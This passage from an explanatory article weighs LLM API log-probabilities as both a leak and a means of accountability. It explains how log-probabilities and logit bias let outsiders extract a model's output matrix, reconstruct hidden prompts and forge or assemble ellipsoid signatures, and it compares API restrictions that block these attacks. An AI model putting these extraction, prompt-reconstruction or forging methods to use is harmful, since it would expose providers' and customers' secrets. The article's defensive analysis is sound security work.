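| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 33.6 million | About $16.5 million |

The calculation is an even bigger obstacle, because doubling the width multiplies the running time by about 64. The researchers estimate, by extrapolating from small models, that it would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They haven't proved that no faster method exists, and the problem is much easier than cryptography requires.

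They suggest that a law could require providers to share their ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If someone sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the reply's log-probabilities against the ellipsoid. But anyone who can check a signature this way can also forge one, so the scheme would work only if the final layer stayed secret. Someone could also cheat by collecting genuine outputs from different conversations and arranging them so that their top tokens spelled out a reply the model never gave. To catch this, the third party could keep a record of every output, or use a prompt-inversion model to test whether each set of log-probabilities fits the text before it.

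The proposal also needs far more access than tracking does. At each position, a user would have to save log-probabilities for at least as many tokens as the model's width, which is in the thousands, so a list of 20 is not enough. A provider could also erase the signature by altering its outputs or its final layer.

### Leak or means of accountability

All this leakage can be considered a fault because providers choose to keep these details private. When OpenAI withheld the size and architecture of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* argues that two seemingly harmless settings undermined that choice, and that later attacks might extract more. Log-probabilities can also expose customers' secrets by helping an outsider reconstruct a company's hidden prompt or learn facts about a picture that the reply doesn't mention.

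But without log-probabilities, customers and regulators have to take a provider's word for what it is running. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The researchers argue that users should demand log-probabilities, especially for open-weight models, and that providers should disclose any change that affects outputs, whatever its cause.

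Allowing tracking and preventing extraction of the output matrix conflict less than they seem to, because tracking needs much less access. It takes one short request an hour, with a list of 5 to 20 tokens and no logit bias. Extracting the matrix takes millions of queries, and all the known methods require a logit bias.

| Restriction | Extracting the output matrix | Tracking changes | Checking the ellipsoid |
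|---|---|---|---|
| No log-probabilities | Slower, if a bias remains | Impossible by this method | Only after recovering them through a bias |
| Shorter list | Slower | Still works with five | Needs a bias to fill in the rest |
| No logit bias | Blocked | Unaffected | Needs thousands of scores per response |
| Bias or log-probabilities, not both | About ten times the cost | Unaffected | Only after a slower, text-only recovery |
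| Noise in the scores | Less accurate | Less sensitive | Fails if the noise is large enough |
| Limit on queries with a bias | Blocked, if attackers can't use many accounts | Unaffected | Needs thousands of scores per response |

A provider that returned a short list of log-probabilities and removed the logit bias would block the known extraction attacks and still let outsiders watch for changes. The scores would still reveal some information, such as the number format and a few facts about images, but an attacker would need to see the scores for someone else's input to learn anything private.

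The ellipsoid check is harder to support because it needs the same thousands of log-probabilities that an attacker would use to find the model's width or reconstruct a prompt. The provider could send them directly to the third party instead of the user, but the user would then have to trust the provider to send the right ones, and the check was meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary.
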